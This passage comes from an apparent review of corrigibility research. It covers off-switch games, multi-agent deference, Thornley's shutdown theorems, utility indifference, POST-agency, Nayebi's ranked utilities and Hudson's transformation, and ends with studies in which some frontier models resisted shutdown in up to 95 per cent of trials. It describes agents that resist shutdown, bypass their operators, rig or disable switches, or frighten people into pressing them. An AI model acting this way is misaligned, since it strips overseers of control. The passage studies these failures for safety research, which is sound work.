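If Robbie now has two possible messages, he can use them to tell Harriet whether he has seen A or B, the cases where a mistake would greatly lower the payoff. If he waits when he sees C, he must send the message for A or the one for B, and Harriet will respond as if he had seen that letter. He does slightly better by acting on C without asking, which averages 39.5/12 = 3.29, than by always waiting, which averages 39/12 = 3.25. With a third message, he can name every letter and always wait again, and the average is 41.5/12 = 3.46.

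The paper's version uses 1 instead of the 1.5 in this table. With 1, always waiting ties with the plan that acts on C, so the example does not quite prove its intended claim. Using 1.5 fixes this. The paper also varies the probabilities of the letters and adjusts the payoffs to match. If C is nearly certain, one additional message changes the agent from always asking to hardly ever asking.

A further example shows the reverse for messages from the operator, where removing them makes the agent wait less. Garber and colleagues explain all these cases in the same way. What the two players know and can tell each other determines which patterns of action they can choose from, where a pattern specifies the combinations of circumstances in which the action goes ahead. Better information makes more patterns possible, and the best new one may require the agent to wait more or less.

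An operator who doesn't consider why the agent is asking can do worse when she knows more. In one example, she learns to recognise a case in which the action is good or bad depending on something only the agent sees, and the shared payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It falls because she begins to stop the action in that case, although the agent would have switched itself off whenever the action was bad. The agent could therefore keep the shared payoff higher by preventing her from learning to recognise the case. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis that also covers the off-switch problem, identifies three factors that can cause an optimal assistant to interfere with a human's observations.

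In every optimal pair, the agent that asks less serves the operator better, at least by the measure the two share. Garber and colleagues reply that this measure may not capture everything she cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it may be a concern. They leave open whether their examples are typical of real situations. Real players also probably would not find the optimal pair in a large game, because deciding whether some pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

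The result about complete communication is the safest of these for a designer, because it allows the agent to always wait. But the operator must be able to take in everything relevant that the agent has seen, which is less realistic the wider the gap in knowledge between them. Nayebi uses an adapted version of this game for a design in which the agent's deference does not depend on uncertainty about the operator's preferences.

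### Several agents under one operator

When an operator oversees several agents, whether one agent should wait can depend on what the others do, even if the operator knows exactly what every action is worth. In the game that Agrawal and colleagues study, each agent simultaneously chooses to act, wait or switch itself off. The operator then chooses among the outcomes the agents have left open. She is noisily rational, picking each available outcome with probability proportional to exp(value/β). The agents and the operator all receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it is likely to be.

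The paper predicts behaviour with pure Nash equilibria, where each agent makes a definite move and none could do better by changing only its own. It calls an agent individually corrigible if the agent would be willing to wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

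If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, a group is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. With two actions worth u₁ and u₂, the operator gives the outcome where both go ahead a weight of

exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) = exp(u₁/β) × exp(u₂/β)

Because the weight splits into a factor for each action, the operator in effect decides about each action separately, with the same chance of error as if the other action did not exist. Whatever the second agent does therefore adds the same amount to the value of all three of the first agent's moves, so it cannot change which is best. The theorem holds for any number of agents and does not require normally distributed beliefs.

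### Two advertising campaigns

The earlier advertising agent, which was only just willing to wait for a marketing manager, comes from an example with two agents. Each agent controls one campaign, and the manager can stop either. If only one campaign runs, it is worth u₁ or u₂ to the firm. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and are together worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, rather than u₁ + u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well and the other to do badly, with normal beliefs whose means are 0.48 and −0.48. As before, the standard deviations and the manager's noise β are all 1.

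The table gives the expected payoffs that Agrawal and colleagues calculate, with agent 1's estimate before agent 2's in each cell.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if it were the only one, but when there are two, both launch their campaigns. If both plan to wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 still prefers to launch, because going back to waiting would lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only pure equilibrium, although both agents would expect far more if both waited.

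According to Agrawal and colleagues, an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm. Each agent prevents this by launching its own campaign before the manager decides, believing that this protects the firm. Once both have launched, the manager has nothing left to decide.

The single-agent limit on noise shows how the numbers work. When campaign 2 is already running, launching campaign 1 changes the firm's payoff from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of

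z = 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂)

The paper proves that agent 1 is willing to wait while agent 2 acts if and only if it would be willing to wait alone with an action worth z. If beliefs are normally distributed, this requires the absolute value of the mean of z to be no more than the variance of z divided by 2β. For agent 2, the difference is 0.6 × (u₂ − u₁).

| | Mean | Variance | Largest mean at which it waits |
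|---|---|---|---|
| Either campaign alone | 0.48 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Campaign 1, with campaign 2 running | 0.384 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Campaign 2, with campaign 1 running | 0.576 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

For agent 1, the mean is lower than before, but the limit has fallen much further. Sharing the budget makes its decision less important to the firm, while the manager's noise stays the same, so she is more likely to get the decision wrong. This effect alone would stop agent 1 from waiting while agent 2 acts, because even if agent 1 had no opinion for or against the other campaign, the mean of z would be 0.192, above the limit of 0.16. Agent 2, which has the larger share of the budget, would wait if it weren't pessimistic, because the mean would then be 0.288, below its limit of 0.36.

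### How much rests on the set-up

Each agent knows what the other believes, but neither treats the other's optimism as a reason to revise its own beliefs. If they pooled their evidence, they might agree about both campaigns, and they would worry less that a manager left free to choose would run the wrong one. If the truth lay halfway between their beliefs, each campaign would be worth 0 on average, and so would launching both. Leaving the choice to the manager would be worth more than 0, because she picks better outcomes more often than worse ones.

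The agents also move at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an agent moving first might credibly signal that it is willing to wait. With their payoffs, the outcome would depend on which agent moves first. If agent 1 visibly commits to waiting, agent 2 does slightly better by waiting too (0.40 against 0.39), and agent 1 gets 0.39 instead of −0.10. If agent 2 moves first and waits, agent 1 launches its campaign. Agent 2 can foresee this, so it launches its own, and both act.

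The paper describes the theorem for additive values as knife-edge, because any slight departure from addition can break it. Suppose two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both go ahead. An agent whose action has a mean of 0.4 would wait if it were the only agent, but if another agent also acts, the mean rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. The theorem fails here, but the failure is in proportion to the interaction. An agent with a mean of 0.3 would reach only 0.45 and still wait. In the advertising example, the agents start within 0.02 of the limit, and the shared budget is a large interaction. A designer who can keep agents' tasks nearly independent, as the paper suggests, should expect trouble mainly from agents whose means were already just below the limit.

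Disagreement between agents makes them bypass an operator only when they also expect her to make mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues note that with a perfectly rational operator and agents that are certain of all the values, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however the values combine. This also holds when the agents are uncertain, because an agent that waits only adds to the outcomes the operator can choose from. If she always picks the best one, waiting cannot reduce the payoff at any values of u₁ and u₂, so it cannot reduce the average payoff either, whatever the agents believe.

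### Agents that might get in each other's way

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an earlier generalisation, gives two agents a choice between two actions, plus the option of letting a human choose for them. The human is p-rational, meaning she picks the better action with probability p. The paper studies particular cases of this game, mostly by computing equilibria for different values of p and different beliefs.

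In one case, the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, but in both games each agent has a best action that does not depend on what the other does. The paper's example is two industrial robots that do not know which of two resources to process. As one would expect, they are more willing to ask a more rational human. In another case, the second possible game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on the other player's. For some beliefs, an agent then becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not derive it from a theorem. The effect appears in computed diagrams for one pair of games, so it is possible, but there is little evidence here of how common it is.

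The remaining case has an adversary, such as an attacker on a computer network, and a defending agent that can ask a human for help. The adversary doesn't know about the human, while the human sees the adversary's move before advising the defender, so the operator knows more than the agent. If p is 1, the defender has a reason to ask when it is uncertain about the payoffs. The corollary states only this uncertainty condition, but the inequalities behind it also require that either action could be the better one. As with a single agent, asking can at best do as well as the better action if p is one half, and the defender never asks if p is 0. The paper predicts that defenders will ask less in realistic networks, which have more actions and more attackers, because an imperfect human's answer is less informative there.

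## Can an agent accept shutdown without judging the operator's reasons?

In all the games so far, the agent leaves the operator in control only if it calculates that her decision is worth having. If it is wrong about her or what she wants, it may conclude that she would be making a mistake by switching it off, even when she has good reason to. Other designs try to avoid this by making the agent accept shutdown whatever it thinks of the request.

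*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for such an agent. It must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that meets these requirements obeys a mistaken press as readily as a well-founded one. If Harriet presses the button by accident when Robbie is about to make a booking worth 35 to her, she loses 35. But no false belief about her judgement can lead him to disable the button.

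### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

Thornley proves three theorems that explain why these requirements are hard to meet together. The first, which came up earlier with fully updated deference, is that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Under the same conditions, an agent that prefers to be shut down will try to cause a press, so only an agent with no preference leaves the button alone.

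The second theorem implies that a useful agent will seldom lack a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can make from 0 to 5 discoveries in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or regards them as equal. If it regards a short run with 3 facts as equal to a long run with 2, then it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. The agent thus has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, and in those cases it cares whether anyone presses the button.

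The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it. It then values finding 50 facts today and shutting down the same as finding 50 today and none tomorrow, and it prefers finding none today and 101 tomorrow to either. So it will sacrifice 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but an agent with no patience at all would be of little use.

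An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition of these theorems. An obvious candidate is the condition that the agent is indifferent to tampering itself, since designers could train it to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button might still talk her out of pressing it or build a decoy. Its dislike of tampering could also be too weak to deter it when an unusually good opportunity arises.

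### Cancelling the effect of a press

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. After an action a, its utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + θ(a) if somebody does

with the correction

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

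The correction tops up the shutdown case until it is worth as much, on average, as carrying on. If P is the probability of a press after action a, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − P) × E[U_N | no press, a] + P × (E[U_S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a]

and P has dropped out. The coffee robot used to raise its expected utility from 0.9 to 1 by disabling its switch. With the correction, it expects 1 either way, so any effort it spends on the switch is a loss. Once someone presses the button, θ(a) is fixed, and the robot can raise its utility only by shutting down. It does so whether or not she meant to press.

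The same cancellation removes any reason to keep the switch working, so the robot leaves a broken switch unrepaired if fixing it would lower its expected utility by even 0.01. It plans as if nobody will ever press the switch. It would even accept a bet that added 0.01 to its utility if nobody pressed and subtracted 1,000 if somebody did, because the correction would make up the 1,000.

The formula can also reward an agent for causing the button to be pressed. Suppose a hotel is worth 60 or −40 with equal probability, so booking it is worth 10 on average. Robbie could rig a device that presses the button whenever the hotel turns out to be bad. The button would then stay unpressed only if the hotel was good, so E[U_N | no press] would be 60. Robbie has prevented none of the bad stays, but with the correction he scores as if every stay had been good.

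Thornley thinks utility indifference shows some promise, and notes that it violates the condition that an agent's ranking of two options must not depend on what other options are available. He adds that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which agents built with this method fail to be shutdownable. Nayebi objects that the method does not ensure that an agent will be honest, or that any agents it creates will also accept shutdown.

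### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

An agent can learn from experience to avoid its operator. Suppose Robbie carries parcels by a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8, and Harriet stops half of his trips on the short one. He learns that the short route earns 5 on average, so he switches to the long one and avoids her interruptions, even though nobody gave him a goal about interruptions.

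*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, aims to prevent this. A safely interruptible learner estimates each route's value as if there were no interruptions, so it keeps taking the short route and stops when Harriet tells it to. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this, because it values an action by the best continuation available instead of the one that followed. A related algorithm, Sarsa, needs a small change.

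*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) notes that this approach works only if the states the agent deals with include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that can see the button and reason about its wiring.

If Harriet presses the switch by mistake, she loses one trip, and Robbie does not learn to avoid her. But he learns just as little from a justified press. If she stops him because the short route crosses a building site, he will set out the same way the next day, and she will have to stop him again. Safe interruptibility protects the switch by discarding the information about U that made a press valuable in the off-switch game.

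### An agent whose goal is shutdown

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, and if it became powerful enough to escape control, it would use that power to shut itself down.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an earlier model by Martin and colleagues, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment and acts optimally shuts itself down as soon as it can. The paper calls this fairly safe but not very useful. To get any work out of the agent, designers have to keep the switch out of its reach and press it only in return for work.

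The agent may then look for a quicker way to get someone to press the off switch. Suppose it loses 1 point for every step it operates, and Harriet will switch it off after it has made 20 bookings, at one step each. It loses 20 points by doing the work, but only 2 if it can frighten her into pressing the switch within two steps. Hudson gives a milder example, in which an agent crosses a grid containing a tile where a shutdown request sometimes occurs. If designers reward the agent for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile until it gets one.

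Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this worry. That would require useful work to be the agent's easiest route to shutdown, so a designer would have to make it easier than every way of alarming a person that a capable agent might find. The proposal was attractive because it would remain safe even if the agent outwitted its designers, so it is considerably weaker if they must foresee the agent's threats.

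*Revisiting the shutdown problem* omits the ban on causing shutdown requests from its version of the requirements. The reason given is that it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This seems right for an agent that truthfully reports a danger, but it doesn't justify an agent creating a danger so that it can report it.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

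Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), gives up completeness. He suggests training agents to have preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers the option it reliably chooses and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

He presents this as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to make an agent do what people want or reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences. An agent may avoid shutdown by manipulating its user or by satisfying her, and whether either counts as resistance depends on those preferences. The length of a run is much simpler to specify. Designers train the agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026)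 tested this method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

His main example is an agent that has ended up caring only about paperclips. People want to shut it down after one step. It can allow this, or use resources worth one paperclip to resist, which makes a second step likely.

| | Allow: probability | Allow: paperclips | Resist: probability | Resist: paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one step | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
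| Shutdown after two steps | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

Resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips on average, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing shutdown, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each run length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of a longer run, and the agent has no preference for longer runs, so it allows shutdown.

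An agent with no preference between run lengths need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Whether or not it resists, there is some chance of shutdown after one step and some chance after two, and the agent can have preferences between gambles that cover the same lengths.

Thornley needs a further principle, which he calls Neutrality, to get from the lack of preference to the choice in the table. Under Neutrality, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one length more likely than another. He expects competent agents to satisfy this principle, and illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. It follows from Neutrality that the agent never resists shutdown when, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing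 shutdown that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more. He thinks this condition almost always holds, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

Neutrality leaves some choices open. Suppose an agent that manages money can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step, if it is still running by then. Taking the dollar is better only if the agent is shut down before the next step. A stronger version, Neutrality+, settles such cases by having the agent add up the utilities for all possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

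This makes the agent capable of long-term work, but it can lead to waste. If shutdown after one step were 99 per cent certain, the agent would still invest, even though investing would earn 3 cents on average and the other choice would earn a dollar. Hudson similarly objects that such an agent treats a tiny probability of continuing past a shutdown command as a certainty, which can reduce its performance and leave it less than fully corrigible.

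Thornley discusses two kinds of case in which his condition that resistance is costly does not hold. In the first, the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests creating several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The second is harder to deal with. An agent that resists and survives may take its survival as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 from a two-step run. Resisting is then worse if the run is short and better if it is long, so Neutrality no longer rules it out.

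Thornley replies that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his numbers, an agent that barely tries expects 11 paperclips if it survives, but it raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Under Neutrality+, with paperclips as utilities, the feeble attempt scores 0 + 11 = 11, the serious one 10, and allowing shutdown 1 + 3 = 4. The agent therefore resists, but in a way that almost never works. That outcome is reassuring, but it depends on feeble attempts being ineffective, and an agent that never resists would be better.

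An agent might also build other agents that lack its neutrality. Thornley answers that exact copies would inherit it, and that altering a copy without damaging its abilities would require a separate training process. The original agent would have no reason to give up anything to hide that process, so people should find it easier to notice.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutral agents perform worse. In one of its examples, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary learner presses the button to have time to collect both coins. A neutral agent picks between the two lengths at random, and would still do so if the extra steps brought a thousand coins. The paper compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes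 jail less likely.

Thornley anticipates the comparison. The tax dodger reasons badly because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. A neutral agent does not likewise prefer a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but the objection in the paper is about the people who wanted the coins. They may also want a delivery robot to wait for a gap in the traffic. If a collision counts as the end of the robot's run, neutrality gives it no reason to spend time avoiding one, so its designers would have to supply a different reason, such as the value of the parcel.

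### Ranking obedience above the task

In a December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but in the operator rather than the agent. Letting the operator say that she can't compare two options helps an agent judge her fairly, but it does not make the agent obey her. They propose a different change for shutdown itself.

They start from an agent whose utility is the sum of a value for the task and a value for how it responds to the shutdown instruction. They show that such an agent cannot be both useful and shutdownable if its preference about shutting down is fixed in advance. The preference has to depend on what the operator says, so that the agent prefers to shut down if she says "shut down" and to stay on if she says "don't".

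Even then, a valuable enough task can outweigh a finite reward for obeying. If obedience is worth 100, the agent disobeys for a task worth 101. Raising the reward to a million only raises the threshold, because ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues give up this property by using a lexicographic utility, which ranks options much as a dictionary sorts words, by the second letter only if the first letters match. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no task, however valuable, can justify disobedience.

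They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data, because any finite set of choices that fits an infinite priority also fits a large finite one. The ranking also does not determine how the agent will treat an operator who has not yet given an instruction. The agent can obey perfectly whichever instruction she gives, but it will achieve more of its task if she says "don't shut down". An agent that can influence her choice therefore has a reason to steer her towards that instruction, unless something else in the design prevents it.

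Nayebi's design addresses this by adding more ranks. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, and the weights decrease in this order:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for either acting alone or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if every statement it makes is true and −1 otherwise
4. caution, which penalises actions that change what the agent could go on to achieve
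5. the task

The weights are finite, but the design assumes a limit B on how much the task can be worth. Suppose every booking is worth between −60 and 60, and the weights are 243 for deference, 200 for keeping the switch working, 122 for truthfulness, 121 for caution and 1 for the task. If the agent acts without asking, it loses 2 × 243 = 486 on deference. It can gain at most 2 × 122 from truthfulness, 121 from caution and 2 × 60 from the task, or 485 in total. It can't gain anything from keeping the switch working, because waiting already gets the best possible score for that. The loss is always larger than the gain, so the agent always waits. If a booking could be worth 1,000, these weights would no longer guarantee that the agent waits, so the designer has to cap or rescale the task utility.

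Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, preserve the switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to pursue the task within those limits. It applies to any division of knowledge between agent and operator, so the odd reversals in the partially observable game do not occur. It also applies to a p-rational operator for any value of p, including one who always chooses wrongly. If Robbie's belief about a hotel's value runs from −40 to 60, he waits for such a Harriet even though waiting is worth −8 and booking without asking is worth 10.

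The agent also has to wait when it expects to do harm. In the original game, the toddler's car stopped by itself when it detected a brake fault. The top-ranked utility penalises an agent as heavily for switching itself off as for acting alone, so a car with this ranking would ask the child.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the operator are logically independent, so an agent can meet the corrigibility criteria for one round and still harm the operator on average. He also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment that contains an off switch, a way to rewrite the reward, and disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. He therefore keeps the five utilities separate.

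When the agent has to learn the utilities, the guarantee becomes a bound on the probability of failure. The bound grows with the error in the learned utility and shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, and the full penalty for any irreversible step, an error of 0.1 in the total utility raises the bound to about 93 per cent, which guarantees very little. Wider gaps would lower the bound, but larger weights also magnify errors in the utilities they multiply.

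The last limit is that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi shows this by arguing that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. However, an efficient randomised check is possible over a fixed number of steps.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

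Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept changes to its goal, including shutdown. He counts shutdown as one kind of goal update, since an agent with a new goal has in effect been replaced. The transformation has four steps.

1. The agent receives its whole reward when it selects an action. The reward is its own forecast of the long-run value of that action under the original goal.
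2. The agent gains the ability to refuse any update at no cost.
3. Its reward for an action is now the forecast value of taking that action and refusing updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
4. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

Hudson illustrates this with the grid and its shutdown tile, adding a button that disables the requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button reduces the reward by 2, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

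| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable requests first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept | 8 | 8 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses. If designers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour, since 8 is more than 5. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts for any δ above 0. Because the agent can refuse, every other way of avoiding requests is a waste of effort, and the bonus makes refusing worse than accepting.

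Thornley found that patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button. With the first step, Hudson's agent has no patience, because nothing that happens after it selects an action affects its reward. It can still plan ahead because the reward is a forecast of long-run results.

Like utility indifference, the transformation scores an action as if no shutdown would follow, but it does not reward Robbie for rigging the switch to go off when the hotel is bad. His forecast covers what would happen if he refused every request, so it includes the bad stays, and the booking is still worth 10.

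Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone sends an update. The proof requires the original goal to place no value in itself on which goal the agent has. Blocking updates must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid blocking them. The formula gives the agent no reward for repairing a broken update channel, because the repair would take time and the score is calculated as if no update will get through anyway. A designer must also build in a working way to refuse shutdown and rely on a bonus to keep the agent from using it. If training fails to instil the bonus, the agent can refuse without effort.

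Like Thornley's proposal, the transformation does not require the original goal to be good. An agent that accepts shutdown but has a bad goal will pursue that goal until someone switches the agent off.

### What the operator still has to get right

Ryan Carey, whose faulty system ignored a shutdown order because of a sign error, returned to the subject with Tom Everitt in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023). Nayebi restates their three conditions for the off-switch game:

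- Obedience: if the operator orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: she orders one whenever, given her own observations and what the agent has done and told her, she should expect the action to turn out worse than stopping.
- Caution: stopping at once has an expected value of at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent and operator meet all three conditions, the result is worth at least 0 on average. In the one-round game, this holds because a vigilant operator allows an action only when she should expect it to be at least as good as stopping, and stopping is worth at least 0 on average.

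A vigilant operator may still press needlessly. If Harriet stops every bad booking and a fraction q of the good ones, waiting for her is worth 18(1 − q) under Robbie's original belief, which falls to 0 if she stops everything but never below. Missed presses are more dangerous. If the value of a booking runs from −60 to 40, and she never presses needlessly but misses half of the bad bookings, the average result is 0.4 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = −1. In the original game, the Robbie who expected the action to be beneficial bypassed an operator who pressed too often and kept deferring to one who pressed too seldom. If the agent always obeys, needless presses only lose the benefit of good actions, but missed presses can let it do real harm.

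Nayebi assumes that the operator is vigilant; his design does not make her so. His truthfulness utility removes incentives for the agent to talk her into pressing the switch for false reasons, but it does not ensure that she presses when she should. Caution is not automatic either. It holds in the hotel game, where stopping is worth 0, but fails for a car in fast traffic if stopping dead would cause a crash.

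*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that designers should require compliance only in specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone has asked it to stop. The paper compares such an agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than leave it, but once its owner tells it to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. Once someone has made one, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

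The paper is right that Thornley's theorems do not show that such an agent would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. It also answers the car example, since designers could exempt a car in moving traffic until it has pulled over. But someone has to decide whether the duty to comply applies, and if the agent decides, its compliance depends on its own model again. Carey's faulty system was certain that its risky option was beneficial, so it would have classed the shutdown order as one it could ignore. A narrower duty to comply is safest when it depends on something simple that people can check without the agent, such as whether the car is moving.

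The table compares how each design responds to an operator's errors and whether the design gives the agent a reason to influence her decision. For every design except deference from uncertainty, the table assumes that training has succeeded.

| Design | She presses by mistake | She fails to press | Reason to influence the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference from uncertainty | The agent stops if it has left her the switch | A harmful action that she allows goes ahead | It bypasses her when it expects her errors to outweigh her judgement |
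| Utility indifference | It stops | It carries on, and has no reason to mend a broken switch | None to block a press, but it may gain by tying presses to bad news |
| Safely interruptible learning | It stops, and does not learn to avoid her | It carries on | Interruptions teach it none, but there is no guarantee if it can reason about the button |
| Shutdown-seeking | It stops, which is its goal | It goes on trying to get a press | A strong reason to provoke one |
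| Preferences only between equal lengths | It stops | It pursues its goal, good or bad | None where influence is costly, except when survival would be evidence of power |
| Obedience first, task second | It stops | It pursues its task | It may gain by steering her towards "don't shut down" |
| Nayebi's five ranked utilities | It stops | The action goes ahead, even if the agent expected harm | Lying or disabling the switch costs more than any task can repay |
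| Corrigibility transformation | It stops | It pursues its original goal | None where influence is costly |

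## How do present AI systems respond to shutdown, and what does that say about the model?

Nobody built today's language models to play the off-switch game, but researchers can still tell a model to stop and record what it does. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the most comprehensive study of this kind is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish.

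### A shutdown that interrupts a task

Schlatter and his co-authors gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

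How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction explicitly covered shutdown in the middle of a task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

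A team at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour, since the models had orders both to finish the problems and to let the script run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that all resistance disappeared when the team strengthened the instruction and told three leading models how to shut themselves down. The models still did not resist when the prompt added that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. Schlatter and his co-authors, who had also tried clearer wording, conclude that resistance can be difficult to eliminate in some systems and situations. Their best evidence is Grok 4, which was not among the three models DeepMind tested.

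The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The coffee robot has no drive to survive either, and resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish. The models in this experiment seem to have resisted for the same reason until someone told them which instruction took priority. The two sides still disagree about how far such an instruction can be relied on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, points out that even a firmly phrased instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that this was a single study of one harmless task, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern.

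The shutdown script runs at a fixed point, however well the model is solving the problems, so the shutdown carries no information about whether the work is worth finishing. In the off-switch game, an agent that expects its work to be beneficial has no reason to leave such a switch enabled. High rates of resistance here are therefore not evidence against the theorem about rational operators.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of recorded work

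*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns any recording of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test by cutting it off at some point, inserting a request to stop, and having a model continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator.

The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs on a command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, there were 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

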